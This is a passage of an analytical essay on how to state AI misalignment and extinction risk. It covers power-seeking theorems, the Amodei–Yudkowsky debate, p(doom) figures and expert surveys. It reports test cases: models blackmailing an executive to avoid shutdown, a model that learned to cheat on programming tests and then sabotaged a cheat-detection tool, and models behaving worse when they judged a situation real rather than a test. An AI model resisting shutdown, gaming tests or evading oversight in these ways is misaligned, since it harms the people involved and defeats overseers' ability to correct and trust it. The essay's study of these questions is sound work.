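The largest gap is between "most reward functions" and any particular trained network, because developers do not choose a network's goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows how much also depends on how outcomes are counted. In its example, engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the robot can count sheep but never leave. Suppose they put nine such states to the left of the junction. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now on the left, so the probability that going left is best for the robot is 3/4. If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy remedy for the danger. If it is wrong, because any sensible robot would regard nine ways of counting sheep as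 much the same, then the number of outcomes in each direction is a poor guide to which way the robot will go.

A defender can answer that money and computing power, unlike a room full of sheep, can be turned into many different things. That seems right, but this answer replaces the counting with a judgement about which goals AI systems will have.

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that power would help an agent, that the agent would pursue it, and that the agent would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorem concerns only the usefulness of power, so it leaves open whether an AI system would have scruples of its own.

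Other researchers have tried to narrow the gap between theory and real training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that a system learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They proved, with some further simplifications, that it would probably avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This is much closer to real training, provided that a trained network has a goal in the required sense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that such results are more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, a speaker should say how much power the imagined system could get, since a chatbot that can only answer questions has little opportunity to seek it.

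### Amodei's objection and his more modest claim

Amodei criticizes pessimists for mistaking a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day have little idea how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong, especially one about what a model will learn from millions of training environments.

He thinks the story rests on several hidden assumptions, one of which is that a model pursues "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and chooses its means purely by their results. His company's research suggests to him that models are messier. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing and picks up many humanlike motivations, or "personas". Later training seems to select among these personas more than it installs a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the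 model doesn't have to work out every method from the goal alone. A model that has learned to behave like a conscientious accountant may never consider taking over the bank to balance the books.

Amodei has a stake in this conclusion, because Anthropic trains its model, Claude, largely by trying to shape its character. But he does not treat it as reassurance, and adds in a footnote that the other hidden assumptions should make people less worried about this particular story and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

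His own argument for the danger starts from that unpredictability. Models develop strange behaviours for many different reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and that share may grow because longer tasks demand more coherence. Some will be destructive, at first on a small scale. He concludes that a model could plausibly be very clever, able to act by itself, consistent in its aims and hard to control, and that such a model would threaten humanity's existence whatever the exact route. For example, a model might decide that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating every other player. It might read moral arguments about animals and infer that humans deserve to die, or imitate the rebellious machines in its training data. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy being villains more than they enjoy what they gain from it.

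He does not expect other AI systems to keep a dangerous one in check, because companies share training methods and their models may all fail in the same way. Still, he rejects even the claim that something will go wrong by default, and calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability".

This version is easier to defend than the five-step argument because it still holds if any single mechanism turns out to be wrong. It is also less informative, since "some fraction" might be one in ten or one in a billion, and almost any complicated technology could go wrong in some way. To justify a serious warning, a speaker needs evidence about the fractions.

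### Whether he attacked a straw man

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the passage about a single narrow goal "a clear strawmanning" of the people who are most worried, and quoted a reply from Yudkowsky. For years Yudkowsky and others had illustrated the danger with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky explained that the single goal made the mechanics easier to follow. He argued that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, leads to the same result: "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything."

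Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals. If none of an AI system's hundred goals has anything to do with people, people are no safer than if it had only one. But Amodei's description is fairer than it looks. If a system wants a hundred things but loses interest in ninety-nine of them once it has a decent supply, nearly all its remaining resources will go to the hundredth. It would then behave single-mindedly despite having many goals, which is more or less what Amodei said the pessimists expect. On this reading, his mistake was to call single-mindedness a hidden assumption when Yudkowsky had argued for it openly.

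Which goals a system has matters more than how many it has. If one of them is that people should go on running their own lives, and the system cares about it enough, the outcome changes. Amodei's point about personas is therefore still relevant. A model that has learned human motives from human writing may also have learned some concern for people, or some cruelty.

Mowshowitz's argument is broader. Power, he writes, is useful for any goal that it does not directly contradict, and especially useful to an agent that is unsure what it will want later. He thinks this applies even to agents that don't judge everything by results. An agent that tried to be virtuous would think it good to grow more powerful, and one that followed rules would seek power within the rules. He concedes a lot with that last claim, since the rules might forbid taking control from people. He also expects the psychological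 messiness to disappear as systems become more capable, because he thinks it is a way of coping with limitations. He offers little evidence for this beyond the way human experts behave in their own fields, though Amodei gives no reason to think the messiness will last.

Mowshowitz does use the word "inevitable", but about a model's copies as a group. He grants that any given copy might turn out well, but says that by default some will become misaligned and gain an advantage from it. Suppose a company runs a million copies and each has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong. If the failures are independent, about ten copies will go wrong, and the chance that none do is less than one in 10,000. At least one misaligned copy is then close to certain, though ten among a million may be containable. Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, however, so there could be far fewer or far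 more failures. A speaker who says that misalignment is inevitable should make clear whether this means at least one copy or all of them.

Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Amodei had reversed the burden of proof by asking for definitive proof of disaster, when the company building the technology ought to show that it is safe. He also objected that Amodei never said whom he was criticising, and that complaint is fair. Amodei would probably have dropped "single" and "narrow" and kept "coherent" if he had named Yudkowsky and quoted him, and readers would have had a better argument to judge.

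### What *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, presents everyone's death as inevitable if someone builds superintelligence. The claim covers any group, anywhere, that builds it with methods and understanding like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can reward behaviour but cannot choose the preferences that training produces. Their book compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced preferences nobody could have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. It calls an AI's mature preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). They argue that once such a system is much more powerful than people, it kills them as a side effect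 of pursuing what it prefers. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reminds readers that doomers have long said this requires no malice.

The book adds that developers get only one try. They can test their ideas while the AI is too weak to resist correction, but the ideas have to work once it is strong enough to win, and a failure then would leave nobody to learn from it.

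The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim. It does not predict human extinction, just as "If the dam breaks, the village will drown" does not predict that the dam will break. The book urges governments to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. Ben, the official who expected misalignment but trusted governments not to build such a system, could agree with the title. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will build superintelligence could also accept it and put the chance of dying this way at 10 per cent.

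People understandably still hear the title as fatalism, because many already believe that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever anyone decides. For them the condition is practically met, so "everyone dies" follows. A speaker who uses the title should therefore immediately add that people can decide not to build it. Even with the condition, "everyone dies" needs an argument strong enough to rule out a lucky result in training and every defence that people might try.

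### The charge that no evidence could count

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu deny that Yudkowsky and Soares have such an argument. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake too. They object to nearly every part of the book, but their essay takes its title from the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory while discounting good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the systems to act friendly, so the friendliness reveals little about what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

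If seeing a result would raise someone's estimate that a theory is true, then not seeing it must lower that estimate at least somewhat. Suppose somebody thinks it 50 per cent likely that AI systems have alien drives, and expects to see blackmail in a certain test with probability 80 per cent if the theory is true and 40 per cent if it is false. Seeing blackmail should raise their estimate to about 67 per cent, and seeing none should lower it to 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that friendly talk is weak evidence, since almost any theory predicts it from a product that companies trained to be friendly, but they cannot say that good behaviour counts for nothing while bad behaviour counts for a lot.

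"Unfalsifiable" is still too strong, because the claim about superintelligence could turn out to be false. But the people who make it want nobody to run the only direct test. Engineers are often in this position. They test a dam's concrete and work out how a sound dam should behave under smaller loads, rather than fill the reservoir to see whether the dam bursts. Barnett and colleagues accept this standard, and say they aren't asking for an existing hostile superintelligence. They want predictions about weaker systems in advance, and complain that the theory has mostly been used to explain results afterwards.

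Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay replied that a sound argument about future systems is itself evidence. They said the worrying behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers deliberately produce it in a weaker system, sceptics dismiss the demonstration as artificial. Their complaint about sceptics is partly fair. But a speaker who relies on behaviour that appears only later should say roughly when it would appear, so that listeners have something to check.

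Barnett and colleagues also think the comparison between evolution and AI training fails, because natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection in it. They find a closer parallel in human upbringing, since a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree. One commenter replied that developers reach all those connections only through a fairly simple scoring rule, which they choose largely by trial and error. Developers can therefore change every part of a network without knowing which changes would make it honest. The critics seem to have the better case about evolution, but the reply shows why alignment is still not easy.

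People disagree about whether we get only one try because they disagree about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. They expect people to notice and correct problems during this period, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A commenter countered with the example of early humans, who were cleverer than other animals for a long time before they suddenly caused havoc worldwide, at a tipping point nobody had identified in advance.

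### What models have done in tests

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of real AI misbehaviour in an online appendix to their book, several of them from laboratory tests. The most famous is blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, reports experiments on 16 models from several companies. In one experiment, the model handled email for a fictional firm and read that an executive who was having an affair was about to have it shut down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves.

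The second finding came from training environments that Anthropic uses in practice, as Amodei points out to critics who call such experiments artificial. In November 2025 the company's researchers reported what happened when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by ending a test early so that it registered as a pass. The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of runs. Amodei's explanation is that the model had concluded from its own cheating that it was a "bad person" and behaved like one. When the researchers told the model that it was welcome to cheat because this would help them understand the environments, the other misbehaviour fell by 75 per cent or more.

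A third result makes all such tests harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release checks. Amodei reports that when researchers altered a test model's internals so that it would treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. Similarly, in one version of the blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

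Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of "alien drives" predicts misbehaviour like this. Barnett and colleagues reply that the misbehaviour isn't alien, since people blackmail and cheat too. They are persuasive on that narrow point, and the persona explanation fits the cheating result well. But that explanation is less comforting than they suggest. One commenter on their essay observed that a single human with superhuman intelligence would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

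They also say that bad behaviour is rare in ordinary use, and that developers repair it when they find it. The 96 per cent is certainly not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail somebody. It is the rate inside a trap that the researchers built. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain traps of the same kind that nobody has noticed, and the cheating experiment is a fair example of one. As for repairs, the fix for cheating worked because the researchers had already seen the problem. (The essay also predates the attack on Hugging Face, in which misbehaving agents did harm outside their own company.)

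Thorstad is more hopeful because language models understand morality so well. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is evidence against the old stories in which a machine follows its instructions far too literally. But in the blackmail experiments some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the message anyway, so what a model says it would do is much weaker evidence than what it has done.

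### AI safety and AI doom

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) sets out to explain what his subtitle calls "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He opens with the grimmer ending of the forecast "AI 2027", in which a superintelligence waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Distinguishing possible misalignment from inevitable misalignment is useful to a speaker because someone can want companies to test their models, publish failures and repair them, as aircraft makers do, without believing that extinction is coming. Barnett and colleagues accept that sycophancy and cheating are real problems that may grow, but see a "huge difference" between these and the conclusion that AI will inevitably kill everyone.

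Those who expect the worst can reply that the same fault could cause both safety problems and doom. An AI office assistant that blackmails an executive is a safety problem, but the same disposition in a system that controls much of the economy may end human control. Amodei's modest claim also moves from small harms to large ones, so he would have trouble saying where safety problems stop and doom begins. The two are clearly separate only if developers can always catch a failure while it is still small.

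Pinker had been debating the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write "AI 2027". In an earlier exchange, Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word. He said that models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better forecasts, and cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He compared "more intelligent" to "bigger", which is ambiguous when comparing a tall thin person with a short fat one but not when comparing a cruise ship with a person.

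Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange, partly because Pinker had doubted since 2019 that each new generation would improve much on the last. But the argument is about capability. A system could surpass people at everything and still have the goals its developers intended, so accepting all of Alexander's reply removes a reason to think AI will stay weak without giving any reason to think it will be misaligned. The letter doesn't address Pinker's distinction between safety and doom, which came later.

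### The claim at three strengths

A speaker has to choose between "could", "probably will" and "will", and each needs different evidence.

| Strength | The claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A very capable AI system could become misaligned and do great harm | A mechanism that survives criticism, and failures of the same kind in existing systems |
| Likely by default | If developers carry on as they do now, a very capable AI system will probably become misaligned | Failure rates from many models, in situations that the models take for real, which stay high as models improve and developers apply their usual repairs |
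| Certain | Any superintelligence that developers train by today's methods will be misaligned | A proof that covers every way of using those methods, or a theory with a long record of correct predictions about weaker systems |

A speaker can already make a good case that misalignment is possible without relying on instrumental convergence. Anthropic has watched a model go from cheating on tests to sabotage, and nobody has shown that a far more capable system could not do something similar on a far larger scale.

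Informed people disagree about whether misalignment is "likely by default", with Amodei on one side and Mowshowitz on the other. Laboratory results show that serious failures happen, but nobody yet has trustworthy rates, because researchers designed some of the tests to provoke failures and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anyone who calls misalignment likely by default should say whether "default" means today's training with no further safety work or includes the repairs companies would make anyway. It is much harder to establish that misalignment is likely even with those repairs.

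The theorems don't show that misalignment is "certain", because they cover most goals, not every system that anyone might train. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that no training run using today's methods could turn out well, even by luck. To conclude that "everyone dies", they would also have to show that no defence could work.

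## Stating how likely a catastrophe is

Interviewers tend to ask anyone who calls a catastrophe possible or likely to put a number on it. The usual answer, a p(doom), leaves out most of what a listener needs to use it: which event the speaker means, by what date, what they assume companies and governments will do before then, and how they arrived at the figure. In September 2026, one of these numbers reached millions of people who had never heard of p(doom).

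### What Hubinger and Hinton said

In reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). This is quite specific for a p(doom) estimate, since it names an event and a period. But ">10%" sets no upper limit, so someone who thinks the chance is 11 per cent and someone who thinks it is 90 per cent could both agree with it. The word "it" also refers back to what AI *could* do, though nearly everyone took him to be giving the chance that it will happen, which is surely what he meant.

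He did not say how he reached the figure or what he assumed about regulation, and MyJoyOnline noted that he did not explain how people would die. He later wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the figure was his own, not an official Anthropic estimate.

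On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on machine learning, whether he believed in a "greater than 10% chance". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as replying, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me". He immediately added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent. A person can know enough to rule out the extremes without knowing where in the middle the answer lies, though Hinton did not explain how he ruled out 1 per cent. Derbyshire then repeated the 10% figure without the caveat, Hinton said "Yes", and she said, "Wow… oh my God." *Newsnight* posted that last exchange online, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*.

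Hinton has used much the same number for other events:

- Fortune quoted him as seeing "sort of 10% to 20% chance" that AI systems will take over, which he called a "wild guess". People might survive a takeover.
- In a public discussion, he gave 20 per cent for catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*
- Later in 2026 he gave 10 to 20 per cent for catastrophic harm with no date attached, and described this as more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate (NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*).

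These answers are compatible, because catastrophic harm within 20 years includes the death of everyone within ten and so ought to be at least as likely. But a listener who remembers only "Hinton, 10 to 20 per cent" cannot tell which event he meant. The same problem arises when journalists list several people's figures together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Hinton's estimate of extinction beside Amodei's 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which might describe a lasting dictatorship in which everyone survives.

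Reports can just as easily change the date attached to an estimate. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gives the date as 2030, but the article takes its figure from Hubinger, who had spoken of the next decade. If the risk were spread evenly, 10 per cent over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year, while 10 per cent over the time left before the end of 2030 would be about 2.4 per cent a year.

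### How people heard the figure

According to Axios, many people treated Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The article's more charitable explanation is that a 10 per cent p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology" within a laboratory. People elsewhere hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

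In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the 10 per cent estimate as a confession. He accused the company's staff of claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction and having no interest in stopping. Newport does not believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, so he did not accept the estimate, but he was angry that people who said they believed it carried on with their work. Hubinger could reply that Anthropic's work reduces the danger, but to show that he would need two estimates, one for a world with Anthropic and one for a world without it.

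Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, responded that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and called the warnings irresponsible and "not grounded in science" (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). On Ezra Klein's podcast, he said of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026)). He is right, and Hinton himself says he did not measure anything. But Huang's zero was not measured either, and it is a far stronger claim. Under Bayes' rule for revising odds in the light of evidence, a person who starts at exactly zero stays there whatever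 happens. Huang also used an earlier date than Hubinger, so the world could survive 2030 and still end within Hubinger's decade. In the Klein interview, Huang made the more useful point that laboratories that cannot control their models should not ship them (Dina (2026), *Don't ship the product*), which people can agree with whether they put the risk at 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks arguing over the percentage concedes too much. He says the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not the probabilities, because the industry has taught the public to be awed by people like Hinton. He has a point about *Newsnight*, where a presenter might have asked what the 10 per cent was based on. But a government deciding how much to spend on precautions still needs a rough idea of the size of the danger, however the debate began.

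### What surveys of experts add

Asking many experts should at least average out personal quirks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They randomly gave different respondents different versions of a question about extinction.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
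|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because people are unable to control advanced AI | 10% |

The first and last rows can't both be right, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the danger easier to picture. The averages, roughly 14 to 19 per cent, were much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. A speaker could therefore cite the same survey for either "5 per cent" or "nearly 20 per cent".

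The choice of expert matters even more. In a 2022 tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument barely brought the groups together. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the specialists' figure rose to 12 per cent and the superforecasters' to about 2. (Superforecasters were not infallible about AI. They thought it very unlikely that a system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two did.)

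The tournament's researchers also surveyed the public. People who had to write a percentage typically gave a few per cent. When the form asked for odds instead, and listed rare events such as death by lightning for comparison, the typical answer fell below one in a million. A change of form can't have changed people's opinions of AI that much, so most people evidently have no settled number to report, and the same may be true of some experts. All of these answers predate the agents and incidents of 2026, so a speaker should give the year with the figure and not present it as what researchers think now.

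### Odds that depend on what people do

In the "grim cosmic dice" passage of his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea of fixed odds as "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". Whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

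The objection is easier to see with numbers. These are invented:

- If governments and companies pace development, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent.
- If they don't, it is 12 per cent.

A speaker who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of pacing should give an overall figure of

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%

and a speaker who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance should give

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%

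These two speakers agree completely about how dangerous AI is but disagree about politics, and a listener could not tell that from "9 per cent" and "5 per cent". The overall figure also leaves out the fact a voter most needs, that pacing would cut the risk by ten percentage points. A fatalist who believed that the chance was 9 per cent whatever anyone did would give the same figure as the first speaker. If the first speaker's warning helped to make pacing more likely, the overall figure would fall, but that would not mean the speaker had been wrong.

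This is a good argument against giving a single unconditional number, but we can still give a probability for each choice people might make, because nobody knows exactly what will happen even after they have chosen. Amodei's own "very small" is a probability expressed in words, and it could mean 1 per cent or one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while one in a million amounts to 8,000.

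The main reason to give a number is that it forces a speaker to be definite. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, learned this in 1951, after his office wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20 per cent to 80. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, used a similar phrase in September 2026, when he warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He was more definite about what would lead to it, writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it for good.

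Hinton gives a different reason. He told The Guardian that people who hear a bus has a 10 per cent chance of crashing do not get on, and said, "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk" (Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*). His explanation is honest, but if 10 per cent only means "serious", 5 or 20 per cent would work as well, and listeners should know that before they base an argument on the difference between these figures.

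### Carlsmith's six steps

Showing how an estimate was put together can make it less mysterious. For example, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. He estimated the chance of six things happening by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

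| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
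| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 per cent. A critic who thinks that companies would withdraw misbehaving systems in time can change step 5 to 10 per cent and get a total of about 1.3 per cent. Nobody can adjust Hubinger's figure this way. Carlsmith also states what the estimate covers. It excludes deliberate misuse, for example, so it is not Carlsmith's overall probability of an AI catastrophe.

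In May 2022 Joe Carlsmith added a note that his estimate of the risk had risen above 10 per cent. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he described a mistake he thought he had been making. He argued that people who expect to be more frightened once advanced AI is in front of them, and who think the fear would be justified, should raise their estimate now.

A writer using this method can make nearly any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a list the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015 of six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, Trump's chance came to about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination. Passing the early stages was a sign that Trump was stronger than Silver had supposed, which should have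 raised his chances in the later ones. People also hesitate to give a step a probability as high as 98 per cent even when they should, and they forget that an event can come about in ways not on their list.

Carlsmith tried to avoid the first mistake by making each step conditional on the ones before. The other two are harder to avoid, and small errors compound. Raising each of his figures by ten percentage points (with step 6 capped at 100 per cent) changes the total from 5.1 per cent to 12.7, and lowering each by ten changes it to 1.6, though both sets of figures would still look quite reasonable.

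The same trick can also make the risk look high. Soares argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are six such things and each has an 80 per cent chance, survival has only a 26 per cent chance, even though each step looked fairly safe. A speaker who uses either method should try the other as well. If dividing the disaster into steps gives a 5 per cent chance of disaster and dividing survival into steps gives 74 per cent, the speaker has learned that the estimate depends on the method.

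### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Speakers often leave out the range and the "nobody knows" because they fear that listeners will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website, they presented figures such as the unemployment rate with and without a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range only slightly lowered their trust in the number and hardly changed their trust in its source. A vaguer statement in words, that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more.

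Research on predictions is closer to the case of AI risk. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), by Lauren Howe and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a national sample of Americans read forecasts of sea-level rise. Readers who saw a best case and a worst case along with the main estimate trusted the scientists more than readers who saw the estimate alone. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust. The gain from showing both cases disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict. Hubinger's ">10%" resembles the forecast with only a worst case, since it is also one-sided, and Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk resembles the statement about storm surges.

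That is no reason for Hinton to hide his ignorance, since it is the most important fact about his number. A speaker who sounds certain also risks losing trust later. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues told British volunteers about a new COVID-19 vaccine in either confident or uncertain terms, then told them it worked less well than expected (*The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Trust fell more among those who had heard the confident version.

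In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that numerical ranges usually did no harm and sometimes helped, while reports of experts contradicting one another usually did harm. Hinton's 10 per cent and Huang's zero are a fair example of such a contradiction. None of these experiments covered human extinction, though, and people may react worse to a range around a guess than to one around an unemployment rate, which comes from a survey with a known margin of error.

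### A sentence that states the odds

A usable estimate has five parts, and they fit into one sentence:

*If [condition], I think there is a [range] chance that [event] by [date], and I base this on [basis].*

A single probability already expresses uncertainty, but a range also shows how readily the speaker would change the estimate given new evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it before may both give heads a 50 per cent chance, but the second should be readier to change that figure after a few tosses, and so should give a wider range. Speakers should state both ends of their range honestly, even if it runs from 1 to 60 per cent, and explain why it is so wide.

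A complete statement, with invented figures, might read: "If companies keep racing and no law slows them down, I think there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems permanently take control from humanity by the end of 2036. If governments control the pace of development, I think the chance is 1 to 4 per cent. I base both estimates on how today's models misbehave in tests and how fast they are improving, but nobody knows how to calculate either probability."

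That is too long for a headline, and an interviewer may well repeat only "20 per cent", as Derbyshire repeated only the 10. The speaker can then answer, "That's the top of my range, and it applies only if nobody slows down."

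## Saying whether AI development can be slowed

Giving separate probabilities for worlds with and without an AI slowdown makes sense only if people could choose to slow down. Many people who warn about AI doubt that this choice is possible. A speaker can deny that doom is inevitable while still describing the technology as inevitable, as Amodei did in one essay.

### Amodei's statements from January to November 2026

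In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January essay in which he called the belief in inevitable doom false, Amodei also described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He wrote that the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", for these reasons:

- The recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
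- If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
- If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
- The technology is worth so much, economically and militarily, that he could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, especially as nobody could enforce an agreement.

He allowed that "a slight moderation" in the pace of development might be possible. If democracies denied autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, they could gain a lead of a few years and use it to build more carefully.

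He was blunter in *The AI Doc*, a documentary released early in the year. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling the director, Daniel Roher, that "this train isn't going to stop" and that anyone who steps in front of it is "just going to get squished". The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) quotes a translation in which he also says that everything was fated. The columnist remembered the force of that remark and was taken aback to see him call for a slowdown a few months later.

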